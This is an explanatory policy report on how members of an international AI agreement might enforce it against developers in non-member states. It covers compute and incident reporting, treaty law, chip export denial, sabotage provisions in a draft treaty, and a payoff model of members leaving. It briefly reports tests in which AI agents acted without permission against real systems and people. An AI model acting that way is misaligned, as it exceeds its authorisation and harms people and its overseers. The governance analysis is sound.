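# How members of an international AI agreement respond when it is enforced against developers in non-member states

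## What an AI agreement asks of its members, and where agreements stand in 2026

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between governments about how companies and public bodies build and use AI systems. It may commit members to report accidents, declare large amounts of computing power, and act against companies whose own governments have not joined. Members can respond to this last commitment by cooperating fully or in part, reporting less, bargaining for exemptions, or leaving. Sometimes the pressure leads the outside government to join. No AI agreement with such enforcement powers is in force in late 2026, so most of the evidence on these responses comes from courts and treaties in other fields.

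Suppose a state that has joined such an agreement has a large data centre on its territory. A local company owns the building and the chips, and rents them to an AI company from a non-member state. The agreement's body (the council or secretariat that runs it) suspects that the tenant is training a system above the permitted size. It asks the host government to report how much computing power the tenant uses and to order the owner to cut off the tenant's access. The government can probably do both under its own law, since the building, the owner and the power supply are all under its jurisdiction. But the owner would lose a customer, and the tenant's government may object.

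The host in this example is a member state, meaning a state that the agreement binds (treaty texts call it a "party"). The tenant is a non-member developer, a company or laboratory that builds AI systems and is based in a state that has not joined (its home state). The order to cut the tenant off becomes a contested action if the home state or some members dispute that it is lawful or fair. A government that doubts the order can refuse it and still send the report. If it also withholds the report, the agreement loses information as well as a means of enforcement.

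### Incident reporting and compute reporting

Incident reporting means telling the agreement's body or other members about AI failures, misuse or loss of control. The information usually starts with a developer or user, then passes to a national authority and then to other governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes recent events that such a system would cover. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

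Compute reporting means declaring AI chips, data centres or training runs above a set size. The data centre's owner or the developer reports these to a national authority, which passes the information on. Training runs are usually measured by their total number of arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

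Both kinds of report gain value as more states send them, and for compute the arithmetic is easy to show. Imagine an agreement that uses the Californian threshold, and a developer that splits one training run between data centres in three member states, with 4 × 10^25 operations in each. Each government sees a run at 40 per cent of the threshold. Added together, the three reports come to 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the line. If one of the three governments stops reporting, the other two reports come to 0.8 × 10^26 and the run appears to be permitted. One silent member has removed the whole finding, not a third of it. (The example also assumes that members report parts of a run that fall below the threshold, which an agreement would have to require.)

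Incident reports are also more useful when governments share them. A government that sees one odd failure may blame a careless user, but five governments that compare such failures may find a defect in the model. Existing rules make little provision for this. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian law and the European Union's AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. If reporting is patchy, the agreement's body also cannot tell whether a year with few reports had few incidents or whether members did not report them.

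Many governments could not yet supply good reports even if they wanted to. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly use channels that governments set up for other purposes, and they fall on businesses that deploy, buy or host AI systems, rarely on the company that built the model. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. The study is a working paper, and its dataset is still under revision. In the data centre case, a member may have no domestic law that obliges a foreign developer to give it information, so a report with little detail may reflect weak legal powers rather than reluctance.

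### The Council of Europe convention

The instrument closest to a binding agreement is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only signatory to have done so in October 2026.

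The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

China is the major absentee. It has not signed, and the Council of Europe does not list it among the states that took part in the drafting. A state that is outside the Council of Europe and had no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties. The United States has signed but not ratified, so it would also be a non-member for enforcement purposes.

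If the convention did enter into force, it would require little of its members. Each party would report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. These reports would cover laws and policies, not chips or training runs. The provision closest to incident reporting requires parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. It sets no deadline and does not define an incident. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would discuss problems, issue recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably. Parties in a dispute would have to negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settling it.

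The convention provides for no sanctions and no court of its own. When it was signed, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird said its vague compliance mechanism and lack of strict enforcement criteria would limit its effect, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

The convention's scope also makes it harder to use against a developer. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The training run in the data centre example would therefore probably fall outside it.

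For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. A developer headquartered in a non-member state can therefore be covered if it does business there. But European authorities would impose any penalty under European law, as the convention gives its own Conference no power to order one.

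Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why governments have signed the convention but not ratified it. Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government gains some credit as soon as it signs, and until it ratifies, it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The article suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal review, and it would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually narrow a government's freedom to regulate. Governments find that harder to accept while competitors take on no similar duties. This is one analyst's reading, not a survey of governments, but if it is right, concern about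 non-members is already discouraging signatories from ratifying, before any attempt at enforcement.

### The declarations and channels of autumn 2026

Governments issued several more texts in the autumn of 2026, none of them a treaty. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 leaders in all. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want developers to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

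The call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undecided. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are among the signatories. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not sign, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reports France's absence.

France led a separate text seven weeks later. The Élysée published it on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same statement as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its main contribution on reporting is a commitment to share more information and build early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as quoted by Global News. Signatories also said they would work towards a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments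 in a common format, so that readers can compare models.

News reports differ on who signed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Global News also includes Japan. Neither lists China. The United Kingdom and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but Al Bayan doesn't list the UK or the US as a signatory.

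American companies have signed the Paris Call, accepting commitments that their government has not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral as signatories, and says that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. This unusual arrangement could give the signatory governments information that they have no power to demand, but it depends entirely on the companies' goodwill. The French safety group CeSIA complained the day after the launch that the text lacks teeth, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French communiqué sets out no timetable or system of sanctions.

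The US government is reluctant to join even modest forms of cooperation. France, which chairs the G7 group of large advanced economies in 2026, proposed a working group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying reporting by Politico Europe, says that the US government would not join a statement with the other six governments and asked them to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House official objected to a vague framework and unnecessary bureaucracy. France had to publish a summary in its own name and plans to resume the talks in December.

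The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, it announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable for warnings because it links the two most important home states of AI developers. But it includes no other states, and an arrangement between two governments cannot oblige a third to cut off a developer.

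None of these instruments has yet been enforced against a developer in a non-member state, so there is no record of how members would respond. The convention is not in force, the two declarations are not binding, and the channel has only two participants. Researchers have drafted treaties with much stronger powers, but no government has adopted one.

### Why other regimes serve as comparisons

Other fields offer experience with parts of the data centre case:

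- The International Criminal Court can prosecute a national of a non-member state for crimes on a member's territory, and it depends on members to make the arrest.
- Trade measures in some environmental treaties restrict dealings with states that stay out.
- The global minimum tax allows participating countries to collect tax from corporate groups whose home country does not apply it.
- Port authorities inspect foreign ships even when the ship's flag state has not joined the convention they are applying.
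- Arms control has the longest record of states declaring sensitive equipment to an international body, and of states that stop doing so.

AI differs from all of these in ways that affect how far the lessons carry over. Private companies build the leading models and hold much of the information an agreement would need. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a London policy institute, that this private control, geopolitical rivalry and institutions without enforcement power are obstacles to global coordination, which will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Tax and shipping are better guides here than arms control because their rules apply to companies and not mainly to governments.

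Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose AI models, so the developer's home state in a serious dispute would probably be one of those two. Past cases in which members of an agreement acted against a small or isolated non-member therefore probably understate the pressure that members of an AI agreement would face.

The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. A few companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and they rely on a few equipment makers in a small number of countries. A supply cut could hurt a developer badly if those countries were members, but if one of them refused to take part, the other members might be unable to make up for it.

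AI changes faster than treaties do. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019, and seven years later the text is still not in force. A dispute over an enforcement measure could easily outlast the model that caused it, and a compute report that arrives a year late may describe a data centre that has since doubled in size. Older regimes often had time to wait for a reluctant member to change its position, but an AI agreement may have much less.

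## How an agreement can act against a developer whose state has not joined

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how other treaties work. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. An AI agreement therefore cannot oblige a non-member to close a data centre, hand over training records or change its laws.

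Members can still do much without the consent of a state that has not joined. In the data centre example, the host government already has power over the building and its owner, and the agreement only obliges it to use that power. The tenant loses a service, but its home state takes on no new legal duty. The same is true when a government keeps a foreign product off its market or refuses a licence to export chips.

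The home state's objection is harder to dismiss if members already have obligations to it. A government in the World Trade Organization (WTO) has promised not to discriminate between other WTO members, and it cannot cancel that promise by signing an AI agreement with a different group of states. It has to justify the restriction under WTO rules.

The developer may also have little connection to any member's territory. A company that trains a model at home, on its own chips, and sells nothing abroad has done nothing in any member state. Members can reply that a sufficiently dangerous system threatens them wherever it is built, but a home state that doubts the danger will also doubt that members have jurisdiction. And if a risk of future harm is enough to establish jurisdiction, every government could claim authority over every training run in the world.

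The objection is strongest when members use force inside the developer's home state. The UN Charter prohibits force against another state's territory, and an agreement among members does not remove that protection from a non-member.

The wording of a draft treaty can obscure these limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has published a detailed proposal for action against non-members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty's first article, only parties may own or operate chips that could, if unsupervised,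 lead to such a system. A non-member has not accepted that rule and does not have to obey it, so in practice the clause can only oblige members to withhold the chips.

### Prosecution and fines

The International Criminal Court is the best-known example of a treaty body with power over the nationals of non-members. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 12, the court can normally hear a case if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction over particular crimes, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court even if no member is involved.

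Supporters of Article 12 of the International Criminal Court's statute argue that it takes no power away from the accused's home state. Any state may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, they say, and a member merely lets the court do so in its place. The United States has long objected that it never consented to the court, and that a trial there differs from one before an ordinary national judge. The court's members accepted a limit for the crime of aggression, for which the court cannot try a non-member's nationals unless the Security Council refers the situation.

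The International Criminal Court can have jurisdiction over a crime when only part of it happens in a member state. In 2018 its judges found that the court had jurisdiction over the alleged deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. A similar rule in an AI agreement would cover a developer that ran part of its training in a data centre in a member state. It would cover a developer that did everything at home only if the agreement also counted harmful effects in a member state.

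A home state can prevent a trial at the International Criminal Court by acting first. Under the principle of complementarity, in Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the court must leave a case to a state that has jurisdiction and is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Non-members can also rely on this rule.

For AI, complementarity would help only if the home state had a comparable law to enforce. If an agreement bans training above a certain size and the home state permits it, the home state has no offence to investigate, so the international body has no national case to wait for. The principle would be more useful for conduct that both the agreement and the home state forbid, such as hiding a serious incident from regulators when the home state has its own reporting law.

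Once the court takes up a case, Part 9 of the Rome Statute requires members to arrest and surrender suspects, collect evidence, carry out searches and freeze assets when the court asks. Their national law must include procedures for doing so. Non-members have no such duties, although the court may invite them to help. If a member refuses, the judges can record the failure and refer it to the assembly of member states. The court has no police, and members have not always made the arrests it requested.

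In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a legal researcher at the Australian National University, argues that anyone designing an enforceable halt to advanced AI should study this court. Most proposals for a moratorium borrow from arms control, but private companies are likely to do much of the development it would restrict. The court is the leading multilateral body that enforces international obligations on persons other than states.

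Pearce is particularly concerned about what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company breaks the rules in one country and then profits from the resulting system in another. A national regulator can inspect the company's work on its own soil but cannot reasonably review everything the company does elsewhere, whereas an international body could. Because the data centre, the engineers and the company may all be in different countries, that body would also need a way to compel third parties to cooperate, and Part 9 has tested wording for this. With complementarity, the drafters would not have to write rules on jurisdiction from scratch.

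He has serious reservations about his own comparison. The court tries individuals, whereas AI rules would mainly apply to corporations. The crimes it tries may also reasonably seem far more heinous than a developer's decision to train an oversized model. He thinks it improbable that governments would put AI development under an international criminal court. He would still want some penalty for non-compliance, and suggests the EU's AI Act as a model. The Act allows fines for prohibited systems of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. He concedes, however, that treaties are usually weakly enforced and that the EU is often an exception.

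Members may find it easier to collect a fine from a developer than to arrest its chief executive. An executive who faces an arrest warrant can avoid travelling to member states, but a company with customers, offices and bank accounts there would have to give them up to avoid paying.

Scher and colleagues discuss criminal prosecution only in a footnote, where they suggest that governments could explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. That would require an amendment to the Rome Statute. Under Article 121, the new crime would not apply to the nationals or territory of an International Criminal Court member that had not accepted the amendment, so a reluctant member could exempt its own data centres.

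Fines require less agreement between governments but more work from each national authority. The authority must show that the developer did business or caused harm in its jurisdiction, and obtain evidence, much of which may be on servers in the home state. If the developer refuses to pay, the authority can seize local assets or make payment a condition of staying in the market. It cannot expect much help from the home state, whose courts will not usually collect another government's penalties.

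Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of governments, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can effectively enforce their rules abroad. Even the EU's data protection law was weakly enforced against big technology companies for a long time. Smaller states can regulate local businesses that adapt a foreign model, but some risks arise earlier, when the developer builds the model.

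Hacker and colleagues therefore want small states to form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national body usually has one vote. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so American and Chinese developers that want to sell in Europe have a reason to follow standards that small states helped to write. This is an argument about potential leverage, without documented results. If it is right, a small member adds little to an AI agreement by threatening its own fine and can contribute more by supplying evidence and supporting a joint decision.

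### Refusal of market access

A government that cannot collect a fine can still keep a developer's products out. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The organisation and national regulators develop minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
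2. The organisation checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Participating states allow the import or sale of an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain has a certificate.
4. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to states without one.

Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, but it does not ground aircraft. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. Trager and colleagues note that this arrangement needs no special powers under a treaty, since each government acts through its own law. It is therefore consistent with the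 rule that a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it.

But under certification of whole states, even a developer with an excellent safety record loses its customers abroad if its home state has poor rules. The home state and some members may well call that unfair, and the ban then becomes a contested action.

Customs officers would also struggle to apply it. They cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model wrote the software for its brakes, whereas an aircraft carries a registration mark. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. They discuss forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from the forest to the shop. For AI, members would have to make importers declare which models they had used, and members would need some way to check those declarations.

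The ban would probably also have to survive a challenge at the WTO. Trager and colleagues think it could, because trade rules let governments protect life, health and essential security interests so long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Internationally agreed standards would strengthen the members' case. The lack of an alternative seems harder to show, since a home state could argue that members should inspect its developers one by one and admit the careful ones.

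To discourage members from leaving enforcement to others, Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification. Each state would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law, and a state that let uncertified products in would risk losing access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would then continue unless governments made an effort to stop it. But such a scheme needs more political will at the start, and it could collapse if a few key markets left, because others might follow.

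Suppose a developer earns 40 per cent of its revenue in member states, with 25 points from one large market and 15 points spread evenly over ten small ones. If one small member ignores the ban, the revenue at risk falls from 40 to 38.5 per cent. If the large member ignores it, the figure drops to 15 per cent, and the developer may accept the loss.

Some evidence suggests that trade measures work better than most other ways of enforcing an agreement. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that international agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws were the most likely to achieve their objectives. But the research compared different treaties, and governments may be more willing to attach trade measures to a treaty when they already care about its aims, which could also explain why those treaties did better.

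### Denial of chips, equipment and cloud services

A few members could deny a developer chips if the key suppliers were based in those states. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this production requires, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-speed memory. The main exception is China's emerging domestic industry, which matters a great deal if the developer is based in China.

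The draft agreement would stop members from selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment without authorisation from the agreement's technical body. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, while sales to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". The draft treats equipment more strictly than chips because a factory can produce chips for many years. Even equipment sales between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, in case the buyer built up a chip industry and then left the agreement.

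Besides refusing export licences, members would have to track new chips from the factory until a declared data centre installs them, give at least 14 days' notice of planned transfers, and stop smuggling. Trager and colleagues recommend adopting the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, which keeps a buyer refused by one seller from finding another.

The most important chip manufacturer operates in Taiwan, which might be unable to join the treaty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would encourage Taiwan to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection, much as it adheres to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would then depend on that declaration to cover the stage of the supply chain with the fewest alternative suppliers.

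Export denial is also slow, because it does not affect chips the developer already has in its home country, which it may keep using for a few years.

It also does not stop a non-member developer from renting chips in a member state. Scher and colleagues leave this open in their draft because members would monitor those chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The draft requires a report and approval for training that uses more than 10^22 operations, and it bans training that uses more than 10^24. They calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the higher one.

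In the data centre example, the host would have to stop any run by the tenant above 10^24 operations, as it would for a local company. Before a run between the two thresholds, the host would have to send the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run on site. Some developers would probably leave rather than hand over their code. Scher and colleagues add that members could go further and bar non-members from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

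Trager and colleagues place more of the burden on the data centre's operator. Under their suggested standards, an operator with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips would need a licence. It could not provide computing power to an unlicensed AI company, and it would have to track and report customers who train frontier models. These numbers are only examples, but by the same arithmetic as for the sixteen H100s, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days. An operator just below the licensing threshold could therefore host a training run large enough that the model itself would need a licence.

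A host government has a reason to prefer monitoring to a complete ban on renting. While the developer trains in a member's data centre, inspectors can see some of what it does. If the host ends its access, the developer may move the work home, where members have no right to inspect.

### Direct disruption

If economic pressure fails, members could try to stop the work themselves. Under Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft, except in emergencies, members would begin with measures such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware.

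A member could take such action only if it had credible evidence that a state or other actor was building superintelligence, or was about to start, in violation of the draft's rules. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government.

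Most other members would have much less to do. Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-member states. (The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It has the firmer wording "shall assist, or not impede".) MIRI's *Summary* confirms that members would have no duty to enforce the ban on non-signatories. A member could decline to join a cyber operation and still comply, as long as it did not obstruct the operation. The draft also encourages, but does not require, members to help detect dangerous activity in non-member states.

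The word "reasonable" leaves much room for argument. A member that closed its airspace to another member's bombers would be impeding them in the ordinary sense, but if it considered the raid unreasonable, it could argue that its duty did not apply.

A single member can take a Protective Action on its own judgement, without a prior vote, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. According to MIRI, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consensus. Either country could apparently block a finding against its own operation. Smaller members would have little say over the action, though the developer's home state might blame them for it too.

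The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how early a state may act before one occurs. Few would describe a training run as an attack. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a non-member whose data centre is attacked has made no such promise.

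The draft's commentary cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Scher and colleagues use precedents to show that a measure is feasible and do not claim that they prove it works. In all three cases the target was much weaker than the United States. The draft also assumes that the United States and China are both members. If either were instead the non-member state where the developer is based, the remaining members could hardly threaten to bomb its data centres and would have to rely on courts, markets and supply chains.

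An unwilling member can do more damage in some of these channels than in others, depending on what it controls.

| Channel | What a member has to do | Where one unwilling member can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Arrest suspects, hand over evidence, freeze assets | Where the suspect or the main evidence is. Other members can still make an arrest if the suspect travels. |
| Fines | Investigate, impose the penalty, seize local assets | Where the developer keeps most of its assets among the members. |
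| Market access | Check supply chains and keep uncertified products out | In a large market, which can remove most of the pressure. A small market matters less, unless products pass through it to the others. |
| Chips and equipment | License exports, track chips, stop smuggling | At a sole supplier, or in a transit country that lets shipments through. |
| Cloud services | Inspect data centres, report training runs, cut off tenants | In the host state, or in any other member with enough spare chips to take the tenant in. |
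| Direct disruption | Assist, or at least not impede | Nowhere in advance under the MIRI draft, though a member can withhold intelligence. In the later review, the United States or China could apparently block a finding of misuse. |

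## A member's choice between cooperating, cooperating in part and leaving

A member that could block an enforcement measure will not necessarily do so. Its choice depends on what it gains from the agreement, what enforcement costs it, and what happens if it leaves. A small model makes these easier to compare. A member cooperates fully if it sends its reports and also enforces against the non-member developer. Its payoff is then:

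b × n + a − c − r

- n is the number of other members that report, and b is what each one's reports are worth to the member.
- a is the value of anything else that only members share.
- c is the cost of reporting.
- r is the cost of retaliation by the developer's home state.

A member that leaves gets 0, or −w if leaving carries a penalty.

Proposals for AI agreements include possible examples of a, c and w. For a, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses a joint research initiative. The cost of monitoring non-members would add to c. The MIRI team expects this cost to deter small countries most, because it is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. For w, a state leaving MIRI's proposed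 treaty would first have to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

### Five members

Suppose an agreement has five members, with b = 2, a = 3 and c = 4. These numbers are only illustrative. While all five report, each member gets 8 from the other four, and 7 once it has added a and subtracted c. Retaliation then costs member 1 only 1, but it costs members 2 to 5 respectively 3, 5, 7 and 9, perhaps because they trade more with the home state. If leaving costs nothing, the payoffs develop as follows:

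| Members remaining | n | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | left | left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | left | left | left |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | left | left | left | left |

Member 5 loses 2 by staying, so it leaves and stops sending reports. That lowers every other member's payoff by 2, which gives member 4 a reason to leave. Each departure lowers the next member's payoff enough that it leaves too, until none remain. Member 1 started with a payoff of 6 and faced hardly any retaliation, but it also leaves because the reports it valued have stopped.

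A penalty for leaving can prevent this. If w = 3, member 5 gets −2 by staying and −3 by leaving, so it stays, and so do the others. But member 5 is worse off than if it had never signed. A government that expects to be in its position will not join unless states that never joined face a similar penalty. A withdrawal penalty may therefore keep members from leaving but also reduce the number that join.

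The other four members could instead compensate member 5. They would lose 12 between them if the agreement collapsed, and a payment of 2 would be enough to keep member 5 in. But other members may then demand payment too. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, illustrates the problem with three regions that divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. They might start with 100 each, but two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority can overturn any other division in the same way, so he assumes in his model that countries make no such payments to one another.

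### Reporting without enforcing

A member can also send its reports but decline to enforce, which is the most important form of selective non-cooperation here. In the data centre example, the host would report how much computing power the tenant uses but would not cut it off. Suppose the member then avoids all retaliation but receives a penalty of 2 within the agreement. Its payoff is 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5.

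Members 2 to 5 all do better by cooperating in part than by enforcing or leaving. Member 1 still prefers to enforce, which gives it 6. The agreement therefore keeps all five sets of reports but has only one enforcer. This is a good result if the agreement's main purpose is early warning, but if it is meant to stop the developer, the result is close to failure unless member 1 is the host or a sole supplier of chips.

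The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for members that do not enforce. It works only up to a point:

| Penalty for not enforcing | Result if leaving costs nothing | Result if leaving costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five report, none enforces | Same |
| 2 | All five report, one enforces | Same |
| 4 | All five report, two enforce | Same |
| 6 | All five report, three enforce | Same |
| 8 | Nobody remains | All five report, four enforce |
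| 10 | Nobody remains | All five report and enforce |

Once the penalty exceeds 7, a member that only reports would do better by leaving. Member 5 then leaves, and the agreement unravels as before. If members can leave without penalty, at most three will enforce, and raising the penalty to get a fourth enforcer makes them lose all the reports as well.

These results assume that somebody imposes the penalty. When four of the five members do not enforce, a majority vote for the penalty would require some of those four to vote to punish themselves. Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes a similar weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to consent to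 its next cap, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel out the penalty.

Barrett contrasts this with the WTO. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel that WTO panels found unlawful. The EU, which had the right to respond, prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The punishment was credible because the injured party could carry it out and the cost would fall on the target.

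An AI agreement could come closer to this by withholding shared computing from members that do not enforce, and the other members would lose little by doing so. In the five-member example, however, a member that did not enforce would lose at most 3, the whole value of a, which is too little to make members 3, 4 or 5 enforce.

### What the result depends on

So far we have assumed that the home state retaliates only against members that enforce. If it retaliated against every member, a member that only reports would get 5 − r, while one that also enforces would get 7 − r. No member would choose to report without enforcing, and with no penalty for leaving, the agreement would collapse.

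A home state that wants to destroy the agreement therefore has a reason to retaliate against all its members. If it only wants to protect its developer, it can concentrate on the members that enforce the agreement. In the example, it needs to raise the cost to member 1 from 1 to just over 2. Then no member would enforce the agreement, but all five would go on reporting.

The model also assumes that reports are as valuable without enforcement as with it. With a penalty of 2, a member that only reports gets 4b − 3 while the other four report, so it stays as long as b is at least 0.75. Reports could lose more than 60 per cent of their value before members 2 to 5 left. Member 1 would then leave too. Incident reports would probably hold their value fairly well, because a government can use them to correct systems on its own territory. A compute report whose main purpose is to trigger a cut-off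 is less useful if nobody will order the cut-off.

Finally, a state that leaves gets nothing from the remaining members in this model, but in reality it may still get some of the benefit. If a state outside the agreement gets 1 from each reporting member, half of what a member gets, leaving is worth 4 while the other four report. That is less than the 5 that members get by only reporting, so they stay. If the outsider gets 1.5 from each, leaving is worth 6 and the agreement collapses. If it gets the full 2, the other members' reports give a state no reason to stay, because it benefits from them equally either way.

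This last assumption probably applies differently to reporting and enforcement. Members can refuse to share incident reports with a state that has left. But if they stop a dangerous training run, that state is safer too, whether or not it helped. A purely self-interested government therefore has a reason to stay in the agreement for the reports and leave enforcement to others.

### Free-riding in environmental agreements

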